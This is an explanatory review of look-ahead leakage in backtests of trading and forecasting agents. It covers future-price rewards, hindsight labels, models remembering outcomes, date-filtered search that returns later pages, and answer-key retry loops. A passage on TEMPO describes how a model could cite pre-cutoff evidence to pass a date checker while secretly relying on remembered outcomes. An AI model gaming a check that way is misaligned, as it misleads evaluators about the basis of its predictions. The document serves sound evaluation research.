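The first term is a Sharpe ratio, with R_f as the risk-free rate. The second deducts a cost of c for each unit of change from the previous allocation. Σ is the covariance matrix of returns, which measures how much the assets vary and move together. Karzanov and colleagues estimate it over a window from 3n days before the decision to 3n days after it, so the reward uses prices from up to 42 business days ahead.

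For example, suppose that shares go on to return 0.20 per cent a day and the mix 0.14 per cent, and that w* is all shares. An agent holding the mix gets a reward of −0.06.

The long window turns out to matter very little. Multiplying out the reward gives μ̄ · wₜ − μ̄ · w*. Today's choice affects only the first part, which is the agent's own average return over the next 14 days. The second part is the same whatever the agent does today, so it works like par in golf, adjusting the score for how easy the period was. The covariance matrix enters only through w* and can't make one action look better than another today. (There is a small loophole. Because of the trading cost, today's allocation slightly changes the next w*.)

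The reward therefore also contains no direct penalty for risk, even though it includes a Sharpe ratio. The test results are consistent with this. The agent returned more than the constant 60/40 mix in all three test periods: 6.4 per cent a year against 5.6 before the pandemic, 12.8 against 10.5 during it, and −0.7 against −2.6 afterwards. But its largest loss from a peak in the pandemic period was 26.6 per cent, against 21.6 for the mix. An agent rewarded only with its current return overfitted the training data and made no profit on new data, so looking further ahead in the reward seems to have helped.

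At test time, Karzanov and colleagues set the reward to zero and judged the agent by its returns and risk. The agent's inputs are past returns and volatilities, some market indicators, its previous allocation and the trading cost. The reward is not an input, so its value at test time could not affect the agent's choices. At the borders between data sets, they shortened the look-ahead so that no training reward used prices from the validation or test data. This made the rewards for the last few decisions before each border noisier, because those rewards rest on only a few days of returns.

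Neither step protects against leakage through the developer. Karzanov and colleagues chose their models on validation data, but they also report how their design choices performed on test data. If those results influenced the design, the test is no longer independent of it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists this problem as test-set erosion. It recommends locking the test set away, and getting a new one if it has already guided decisions.

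### When the reward reaches the agent's inputs

Some agents take their last action and last reward as inputs, a common design that lets them adapt as they go. With the 14-day reward above, the reward such an agent received on Tuesday for Monday's allocation would depend on 13 days of returns it could not yet know. Low regret after holding shares would be a signal to keep holding them.

Setting the reward to zero at test time would remove this leak from the test, but the agent would still have learned to rely on an input that is now always zero. The developer has to leave the reward out of the inputs from the start, or hold it back until the 14 days have passed.

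Scaling inputs with statistics from the whole data set can also leak later prices. This did little harm in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the trader only ranked shares against each other, but the risk is greater for an agent that decides when to sell a single share. Suppose a developer rescales the share's price so that the lowest price in the whole history becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. When the input is 1, the agent can tell that the price will never be higher, so it can follow the rule "sell at the highest point". Splitting the data into training and test sets afterwards does not remove the leak because, as *Model validation in machine learning* explains, the fitted transformation has already used information from the test data.

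With the right order of events, even a reward that the agent sees is harmless. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, fixes that order in a simulated currency market with hourly bars:

1. The agent observes the close of bar t.
2. It chooses an action.
3. The simulator fills the order at the open of bar t + 1, after adding the costs of trading.
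4. The simulator values the position at the close of bar t + 1.

The reward uses prices only up to that last close, which the agent also sees in its next observation, so it doesn't get any price early through the reward. Saidd also fits the input scaling only on training data.

An agent trained with correctly timed rewards may still have learned nothing that holds on new data. Saidd reports results only on the training data and makes no claim beyond it. The main agent takes a million steps through 20,000 hourly bars of the euro–dollar rate, about 50 passes over the same data, and finishes with a return of 57 per cent on those bars. Saidd does not use the 5,000 bars from 2025 that could have served as a test.

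### Learning to exit from hindsight

Exits are harder to teach than allocations, because the value of holding depends on when the agent will later sell. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) trained an agent to decide when to close a short straddle on the S&P 500 index. In a short straddle, the trader sells a call and a put with the same strike price and expiry date, collects the price of both, and at expiry pays the difference between the index and the strike. The position makes a modest profit if the index stays near the strike and can lose heavily if it moves far. Each straddle starts about 20 trading days before expiry, and the agent decides every half hour whether to hold it or buy the options back.

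The first stage of training uses labels made with hindsight. For each straddle from 2016 to 2023, Wang and colleagues computed the profit from closing at every possible moment after the first two days and found the most profitable one, τ*. They labelled every moment before τ* "hold" and every moment from τ* onwards "exit". A small neural network then learned to predict the labels from 17 inputs, such as the time left and the current profit. All 17 are available at the time of the decision, so the trained network passes the two-histories test even though the labels fail it.

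Copying the exit that was best in hindsight is a different task from learning the best stopping time. Suppose a trader has a profit of 10 and must either exit now or hold to expiry. In nine cases out of ten the profit grows to 12, and in the tenth the trade ends in a loss. Nothing in the inputs distinguishes the ten cases. The table compares a large loss with a small one.

| | Loss of 40 in the bad case | Loss of 4 in the bad case |
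|---|---|---|
| Share of cases labelled "hold" | 90% | 90% |
| Average profit from holding | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| Profit from exiting now | 10 | 10 |
| Average profit with perfect hindsight | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The trader should exit in the first column and hold in the second, but the labels are identical in both because they record only which choice was better in each case, not by how much. A network that copies the more common label will hold in both columns. Wang and colleagues give the rarer label extra weight, which corrects for its rarity but not for the money at stake. The error arises naturally with short straddles, where small gains are frequent and large losses are rare.

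The second stage starts from the trained network and replaces the labels with a reward. While the agent holds a position, the reward follows the change in the position's value, with adjustments for factors such as the risk of a large loss. When the agent exits, the reward is the realised profit minus a trading cost. For each decision, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from then to the end of the trade (Gₜ) and subtracts V(sₜ), an estimate of what the agent usually earns from that state. If the difference is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely.

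Gₜ includes later prices, but it also depends on the agent's own later actions. If the agent holds, a later peak counts towards the reward only if the agent sold at it. In the first column of the table, holding earns 6.8 on average and exiting earns 10, so training on Gₜ favours exiting.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on straddles from January 2024 to June 2026. For policies whose training involves chance, the figures are averages over five or seven runs.

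| Exit policy | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hold to expiry | 11.56% | 0.44 |
| Profit target and stop-loss | 1.91% | 0.14 |
| Reinforcement learning from a random start | 0.18% | −0.10 |
| Hindsight labels only | 35.57% | 1.60 |
| Hindsight labels, then reinforcement learning | 37.54% | 1.70 |
| Best exit in hindsight (impossible to trade) | 373.02% | 6.31 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the labels. Reinforcement learning added about two percentage points, and the evidence for that is mixed. One statistical test on matched trades gave p = 0.32 and another gave p = 0.027, and the added gain shrank to 0.45 points when every trade had the same size. Reinforcement learning without the labels made no progress, so the labels were a good starting point here despite their theoretical flaw. This may not hold for other problems. Karzanov and colleagues tried three ways of first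 training their portfolio agent to imitate the hindsight allocation, and none beat training from scratch.

The learned policies earned roughly $1,800 to $1,900 per trade, about a tenth of the hindsight profit of $19,261. Much of that gap would remain for any policy that cannot see later prices, just as no such policy can average 11.8 in the example above.

An exit rule that raises a Sharpe ratio from 0.44 to 1.60 should be checked for leaks, judging by Kaminski and Lo's work on stop-losses. Part of the gain may be legitimate, because their formula assumes that the investor moves into cash, whereas here an early exit freed capital for another straddle. The network made about 559 trades, compared with 425 for the passive strategy. The other obvious place to look is the boundary between the training and test periods.

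### Rewards that cross into the test period

A long reward horizon can leak test prices into training even if the reward is never one of the agent's inputs. Suppose training ends on the last trading day of December, the test begins on the next trading day, and each reward covers the 20 trading days after a decision. The reward for a decision at the final December close then depends on 20 days of test prices, the reward for a decision one day earlier depends on 19, and so on back through the month. If prices rose in January, the agent learns to buy in conditions like those of late December. Conditions in early January are similar, so the agent buys again in the test, and its profit looks like skill.

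Purging means dropping every training example whose reward or label reaches into the test period. If the reward or label covers the H days after each decision, those examples are the last H decisions before the test period. An embargo leaves a further gap of unused days, because days close together resemble each other even when no reward covers both. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) predicts the direction of next-day price moves from overlapping windows of past data and uses an embargo of 20 trading days. In *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026), purge width and embargo width are separate quantities, and the dependence between training and test data becomes negligible only once the embargo is about as long as the data's memory.

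The two measures can use up a lot of data. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) drops 140 dates between training and validation and another 140 between validation and test, so each round loses 280 dates to protect the 252 used for validation and testing.

Wang and colleagues report no purge or gap between 2023 and 2024, so a straddle sold in December 2023 could have a label based on January 2024 prices. The overlap affects about 1 per cent of the training period and 3 per cent of the test period, which is too little to explain a gain of 24 percentage points. They also set aside a random fifth of the half-hourly training rows for validation. This validation is far too easy, because the label changes at most once in a trade and rows half an hour apart nearly always share it. They acknowledge the problem and did not use this validation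 to choose the final network.

Trading-R1 has a more serious problem at the borders of its test period. Xiao and colleagues tested it on June to August 2024 and trained it on the rest of January 2024 to May 2025, so the training data surrounds the test period. If the labels are computed from later prices, those from late May 2024 use June prices. Inputs from early September include the previous 15 days of prices and 30 days of news, mostly from August. A purge and an embargo would remove these overlaps.

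They would not remove the nine months of later training data on the same companies, from which the model can learn which shares did well after the test. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, warn that a test can be "out of sample" and still use information from after the decision, whether in the model's inputs or its parameters. The 8.08 per cent that Trading-R1 earned on Nvidia shares in the test is therefore weak evidence of what it could have earned in the summer of 2024. A fair test would use a model trained only on data from before June 2024, or would start after May 2025.

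## Tests on past events whose outcome the model remembers or looks up

Trading-R1 had training data from after its test period because its developers divided the data that way. A general-purpose language model can have such data without anyone choosing it. Developers train these models on a large part of the public web, up to a date called the training cutoff, and that text reports how elections, lawsuits and share prices turned out. A harness may give the model a question about 2022 and only documents from 2021. If the training text runs to 2024, the answer may already be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape the model's output.

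The two-histories test covers leakage through a model's training. Suppose two histories are identical up to the end of 2021, and a company goes bankrupt in 2022 in only one of them. Models trained on the 2022 news from each history would have different weights, so they could make different forecasts from the same 2021 documents. A harness that controls only the documents therefore doesn't prevent this leakage.

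An agent that can search the web can also look up the outcome, because a search for old pages often returns text that someone wrote later. The leak through search and the leak through the model's memory need separate fixes.

### What the weights retain

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, directly tested models' memory of 2,226 dated facts from 1999 to 2026, covering US economic statistics, month-end share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. Each question offered three or four answers. Chance was about 27 per cent after controls for easy guesses, such as repeating last month's figure. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of September 2024, got 76 per cent right.

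Telling the model to forget does not work. When the prompt asked GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before, its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. The share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome already fell from 39 to 1 per cent, so the instruction mainly changed how the model described its answers. With that instruction, it was right 83 per cent of the time for events up to its cutoff and 39 per cent for later events.

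Asking the model what it knows does not work either. GPT-5 chose the option of not knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, and guessed 55.51 dollars, which was correct. Across all the facts it claimed not to know, it was right 61 per cent of the time. A developer who kept only those questions would still be testing memory. (A coding model can remember the published fix for a bug in the same way.)

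A developer's published cutoff is a rough guide. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to chance after the middle of 2021. A model may also know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They don't treat this as proof, because the press had discussed a November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day.

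Estimates of how much a model remembers vary a lot. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85 per cent on share prices to 93 per cent on how shares reacted to events. But Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on only 33 per cent of share prices. Their questions cover more years, including some after the cutoff, and are scored differently, but the gap is too wide to take either figure as GPT-4o's memory for prices in general.

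### Returns before and after the cutoff

If an agent profits from remembered prices, its advantage should shrink when the test moves past the training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, using shares from the NASDAQ-100 index, in two six-month periods, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. The market rose by nearly the same amount in both periods, 13.79 and 13.35 per cent, but every agent did much worse in the later period. Total returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower than in the earlier one, and Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower.

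Matching the two market returns rules out the simplest rival explanation, that the agents traded in a worse market. But two markets can rise by the same amount and still suit different strategies. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters, because it includes simple trading rules that cannot remember outcomes. It uses the same 2021 and 2024 periods with five technology shares (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla), and holding all five returned about 25 per cent in each period. The table gives each strategy's return minus the return from holding, in percentage points.

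| Strategy or model | Training cutoff | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy recent winners | none | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
| Buy recent losers | none | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Moving-average rule | none | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |
| Random trading | none | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
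| DeepSeek 3.2 | July 2024 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Pitinf-Small | January 2020 | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Medium | January 2020 | +2.44 | +3.29 | +0.85 |
| Pitinf-Large | January 2020 | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |

Two of the memoryless rules lost more than 10 points between the periods, so a fall of that size can happen without a leak. The three ordinary models fell somewhat more, by 15 to 22 points. The commercial Pitinf models are better evidence. Their developer says they contain nothing from after January 2020, so both periods were new to them, and their results hardly changed. Pitinf-Small's steady result is less informative, because the model stayed within 0.3 points of holding the shares and so had no advantage to lose.

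Each period in Benhenda's study covered only six months and five shares, and the language models made one decision a month. Benhenda describes the study as a proof of concept and calls for testing 20 to 30 shares from several industries over at least four periods.

Results from short tests like these can vary widely. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a published trading agent that was tested on three shares for three months. Li, Kim and colleagues also reran FinMem, one of the five agents in *Profit Mirage*, on Tesla shares over the same six months that its developers had used. The developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68, but the rerun gave 0.93 with one version of GPT-4o and 0.40 with another. When Li, Kim and colleagues extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, most of the reported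 advantage of language models faded, even though most of those years came before the models' cutoffs. A longer or broader test can therefore lower returns, and a model that has read about past prices won't necessarily profit from them.

### Stale knowledge looks like lost memory

Better-matched markets cannot rule out another explanation. A model legitimately knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts should get worse with time even if it remembers no outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this on yes-or-no questions.

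They used the Brier score, the usual measure for such forecasts. If p is the probability that the forecaster gives to an event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

(p − y)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A model's overall score is its average over all questions.

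Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061. A researcher running a before-and-after comparison would have called this gap leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and outcomes alone cannot separate skill, fresh knowledge and memory, however many questions the test contains. The same scores could come from a model that remembers outcomes or from one whose knowledge has gone out of date.

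To tell memory of outcomes apart from the effect of knowledge going stale, a researcher needs information from outside the test. One option is a control model that goes out of date at the same rate but has not seen the outcomes. Another is to look for a sudden change at the model's cutoff, since knowledge should go stale gradually while memory of outcomes stops at once. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

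Remembering outcomes improves a model's forecasting score. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. That copy's Brier score was better by about 0.01 after one document per question, and by 0.063 after 64. Even a partial memory helps a good deal. If an honest forecast would be 70 per cent and a partial memory moves it halfway to certainty, to 85 per cent, then when the event happens the Brier score is 0.0225 instead of 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces its Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w).

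Two other experiments in *Profit Mirage* avoid comparing periods. In one, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the agents' inputs, for example by deleting an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random walk. Between 69 and 82 per cent of predictions stayed the same. Agents that recall what happened and ignore their inputs could produce this result, but so could agents that nearly always recommend buying. All the dates in this experiment came before the cutoff, so it doesn't show how often predictions would stay the same when the agents have no outcome to remember.

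In the other experiment, they deliberately trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on dates in that period rose from 52 to 72 per cent for one model and from 55 to 77 per cent for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth in both. This is direct evidence that training on outcomes can inflate a backtest. It is still unknown how much of the agents' 50 to 72 per cent drop came from memory.

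### Subtracting the memory

FinCAD, a method from Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tries to damp remembered outcomes while the model is writing its answer. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a score. FinCAD computes these scores twice. One prompt contains the market data that the agent is supposed to use. The other leaves out the data and asks the model to recall what happened. The method then combines the two:

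adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory.

For example, suppose the prompt with data gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, so the model would choose "buy" 73 per cent of the time. The memory prompt gives them scores of 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the model is equally likely to choose "buy" or "sell".

The strength of the correction, α, has to vary because a model may be confident about Nvidia in general without remembering any particular quarter. For each company, FinCAD first measures the model's confidence about whether the share price rose or fell after each of 12 past dates. It applies the correction only on dates when the model is more confident than its average for that company, and uses a stronger correction if the model's confidence varies a lot between dates.

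Li, Wang and Ma tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five famous shares from 2010 to 2020. The average cut in returns was 67.1 per cent for the worst-affected model and 45.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows what Qwen2.5-14B turned 100,000 dollars into with each share.

| Share | Buy and hold | Agent | Agent with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1,379,000 | $1,089,000 | $237,000 |
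| Microsoft | $654,000 | $652,000 | $255,000 |
| Apple | $1,106,000 | $982,000 | $806,000 |
| Netflix | $4,075,000 | $2,572,000 | $1,491,000 |
| Amazon | $1,355,000 | $1,237,000 | $889,000 |

In 2025, after the cutoff, FinCAD changed this model's average result on the same shares by only 1.8 per cent. The cut in 2010–2020 was also smaller for less famous companies, at 26.7 per cent for a mid-sized company and 0.9 per cent for a small one. One would expect both results if the method removed memory and little else. A changed market cannot explain them, because each comparison uses the same agent on the same dates.

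The table also shows that even without FinCAD, the agent earned less than buy and hold on all five shares, which is odd for an agent that remembers where prices went. All five rose steeply in those years, so anything that made the agent buy less would have cut its returns, whether or not it removed any memory. The 2025 result doesn't show whether FinCAD removed memory, because α was nearly always zero that year and the method hardly intervened. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they cannot tell exactly how much of a change in returns comes from memory and how much from reasoning.

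FinCAD may be more useful for choosing between models. Across eleven models trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, it raised the average correlation between their rankings in 2010–2020 and in 2025 from 0.779 to 0.846. Hiding company names instead lowered the correlation to 0.547, and a stronger instruction not to look ahead lowered it to 0.482. The starting figure was high, so memory had not changed the ranking much, and the comparison uses one run per model and one later year. FinCAD also needs access to individual token scores, which many commercial models don't provide. It can reduce performance on other tasks too, and one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 21 points.

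### Searches that return later pages

Forecasting agents usually search for news before they answer. To test them on old questions, many researchers restrict the search engine to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer. Its ratings exactly matched human ratings on 76 per cent of a sample.

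At least one page contained major later information for 71 per cent of questions on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer itself for 41 per cent of questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo.

El Lahib and colleagues found four ways in which this happens, and only the first would occur to most people:

- The owner of a page updates it. For a question from 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
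- Something beside the text is new. A 2016 article on the same subject carried a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.
- The date is wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something is missing. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

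Older questions leak more, because website owners have had longer to change the pages. About 46 per cent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27 per cent for questions from 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with 93 questions from 2025, after the cutoff of the model they tested. With only clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242, barely better than always answering 50 per cent. With only pages that contained major later information or the answer, it was 0.108. The difference shows how much leaked pages can improve forecasts, but it overstates the error in a typical backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the leaky condition left out the clean pages, which in practice outnumber leaky ones and may distract the model.

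A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even if the pages themselves have not changed. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a filter for pages from before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's virology institute. The rankings reflected what people wanted to read after those events, so they gave clues about what had happened.

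### Questions that give away their answers

A harness can also leak answers through its choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. Suppose someone from 2035 asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040, and promises to grade the answer immediately. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040.

Real question sets contain the same flaw. In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably have wondered whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher who collects resolved questions in 2025 will include this one. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved as "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known data set, and at least 10 per cent in another, had answers that could be deduced in this way. By keeping only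 resolved questions, the researchers who built these sets had in effect filtered them by outcome, as some option studies filtered trades by their final price.

The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of grading. For grading in 2025, this rule excludes "Will she live to be 100?" but allows "Will she be alive at the end of 2024?"

Writing questions after the event causes a different problem, because the questions can give away their answers. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so questions drawn from them lean towards events that occurred. The questions can also be so specific that nobody would ask them without knowing the story. One data set includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. On yes-or-no questions from that data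 set, even weak classifiers that relied on such clues were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

Paleka and colleagues have not shown that these flaws explain any published forecaster's score. They change a result only if the model exploits them, which could happen without anyone noticing. The flaws still make claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust, especially when the model could have read the human forecasts it supposedly matched. Copying a forecast that was public at decision time is not look-ahead, but it doesn't show independent skill.

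### Archives of the past web

Waiting for open questions to resolve would avoid these leaks, but it takes months. The alternative is to save the web as it stood. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, the company runs research agents while a question is still open and stores the 10,000 to 20,000 pages they find. Later agents can search only this collection, so they don't see subsequent edits to the pages. However, El Lahib and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's published system used live Google rankings to order the stored pages, which could introduce the bias that Paleka and colleagues describe.

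*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that an archive also limits agents to what its makers collected. The paper offers a test in which agents search both an archive and the live web for material published before the question's date. Agents can find more this way, but the reliability of the result depends on the accuracy of the publication dates.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive whose dates are easier to trust. It holds 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The database checks each item's posting time against the simulated date before the agent can read it. The questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, so researchers can compare a forecast with the market price on the same date.

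Under these conditions, searching improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models tested. The largest relative improvement was 23 per cent, from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching made forecasts worse on questions about whether a song would reach number one, because agents took fans' enthusiasm as evidence that it would. Search without leakage can therefore help overall, although clean pages made almost no difference in the study by El Lahib and colleagues.

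These gains are probably larger than they would be for Polymarket questions in general. To make sure that Reddit had useful information, Ye and colleagues ran an automated check that used each market's outcome to look for earlier posts supporting it. They kept only the 216 markets with strong evidence. The agents had no access to later information, but selecting the questions this way favoured searching. Hindcast also does nothing to stop a model from remembering outcomes. It relies on models that are older than the questions, so testing a newer model requires newer markets and posts.

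FutureSearch faced the same limit. Its main model at the time of writing had a cutoff of July 2025, so FutureSearch could test only a few months of events. Going back further would have meant using an older, weaker model.

### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text from before the test period can't remember what happened during it. Researchers have built several families of such models, including TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. The ones that Qian and colleagues tested have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They showed no sign of remembering events after their cutoffs, but they were also near chance on facts from before them, which makes them a poor substitute for the models that people want to test.

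The Pitinf models are larger, with more than 500 billion parameters in the biggest version, and they did well in Benhenda's small study. Because they are proprietary, an outside researcher would have to test whether their training text ends in January 2020. Dated models also need replacing as the test moves through time. A model with a 2020 cutoff cannot remember the outcome of a decision made in 2024, but it also lacks four years of news that a real trader would have had. Using a series of yearly models requires a new round of training for each year.

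### A reward for citing old evidence

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) leaves the model's memory of outcomes in place and trains the model not to use it. The model must list its evidence with dates, explain its reasoning and then make a prediction. Another language model checks the dates and counts the claims that rest on information from after the question's cutoff date.

The model writes a group of answers to each question. If any answer in the group contains a late claim, each answer receives a reward of exp(−0.5n), where n is the number of late claims in that answer, regardless of accuracy. A clean answer then receives 1, an answer with one late claim 0.61, and an answer with two 0.37. If all the answers are clean, the reward depends on how good the prediction was, with adjustments for the quality of the evidence and reasoning. This prevents the model from increasing its reward by using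 a few late claims to improve its forecast.

Zhang and Stadie tested two models on ranking shares, predicting athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. When only instructed to respect the cutoff, the models used later information in 2 to 13 per cent of their claims. Training with TEMPO reduced this to between 0.6 and 3.7 per cent. Giving a model without this training date-filtered search results sometimes increased the percentage. For one model predicting salaries, it rose from 8 to 18 per cent because the search returned the contracts themselves.

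TEMPO checks the evidence that the model cites, but the model may have based its prediction on something else. A model that remembers that a share price fell in March 2020 can cite a pessimistic report from 2019 and pass the check. Training might encourage this, because once the citations pass, the reward goes to the answer closest to the known outcome.

The results on shares do not rule out hidden memory. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5. The untrained models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on questions from after their cutoffs, no better than chance. After training, the models scored 0.625 and 0.630 on the period from December 2019 to June 2020, which they could remember. Zhang and Stadie take this as evidence of real prediction from valid information, but hidden memory would produce the same gap. The training questions on shares also covered July 2020 to June 2024, which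 is after the test period. Trading-R1 has the same flaw. A fairer check would test whether the trained models still beat 0.5 on the questions from after their cutoffs.

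## Retry loops that stop when the answer key says the answer is right

A test can leak the answer even when the question is new to the model. Many agents get several attempts at a task, reviewing their answer after each one and trying again. In some tests, the harness compares each answer with the answer key and ends this loop at the first match. The model never reads the key, but the decision to stop depends on information that nobody would have in real use, much like a decision to sell at the highest price, which is only known afterwards.

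Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of three independent attempts. If the loop stops when an attempt matches the answer key, 60 per cent of questions stop after the first attempt. The second attempt gets 60 per cent of the remaining 40 per cent right, which adds 24 points, and the third adds another 9.6. The total is 93.6 per cent, or 1 − 0.4³. If the harness always submits the last attempt instead, the same model scores 60 per cent, so using the answer key to stop the loop adds 33.6 points.

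The two-histories test shows the leak by comparing two runs in which the model gives the same first answer to the same question and only the answer key differs. The harness stops in the run where the key matches the answer and continues in the other, so its exit rule is not a stopping time. This is true even if the key is years old, as long as neither the agent nor its user can consult it when the agent has to submit an answer.

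The loop also leaks information because the model can infer from a request to try again that its last answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a program that guesses at random without repeating an answer has a 20 per cent chance of being right on its first guess. If the loop continues until the answer key confirms a correct answer, that chance rises to 60 per cent by the third guess.

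### Self-correction with and without the key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some well-known results came from this kind of loop. Papers on two methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported that language models improve their answers by reviewing them, but both methods used correct answers to guide the process.

Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the answer key deciding when to stop, on three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The model answered, criticised its answer and answered again, for at most two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full sets and GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

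| Model and questions | First answer | Key ends the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

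Every score rose with the answer key but, without it, was lower after two rounds than at the start. Some of the drops are small enough to be noise (two points on 200 questions is four questions), but GPT-3.5 lost almost half its correct answers on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also got worse, and rewording the request for a review did not help.

A little algebra explains the pattern. Let b be the share of questions the model gets right at first, f the share on which a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and d the share on which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. After one revision, the scores are

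without the key: b + f − d
with the key: b + f.

A loop that stops when the answer key marks an answer right never revises a right answer, so it can't score below the first answer, however badly the model revises. Huang and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell whether their own reasoning was correct. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K more often than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them.

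Letting a model try several times can help even without an answer key. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K question several times and took the most common answer. The score rose from 76.7 per cent with one response to 82.5 with three and 88.2 with nine. A majority vote uses only the model's own answers, so a real user could run it too.

### What later models can correct

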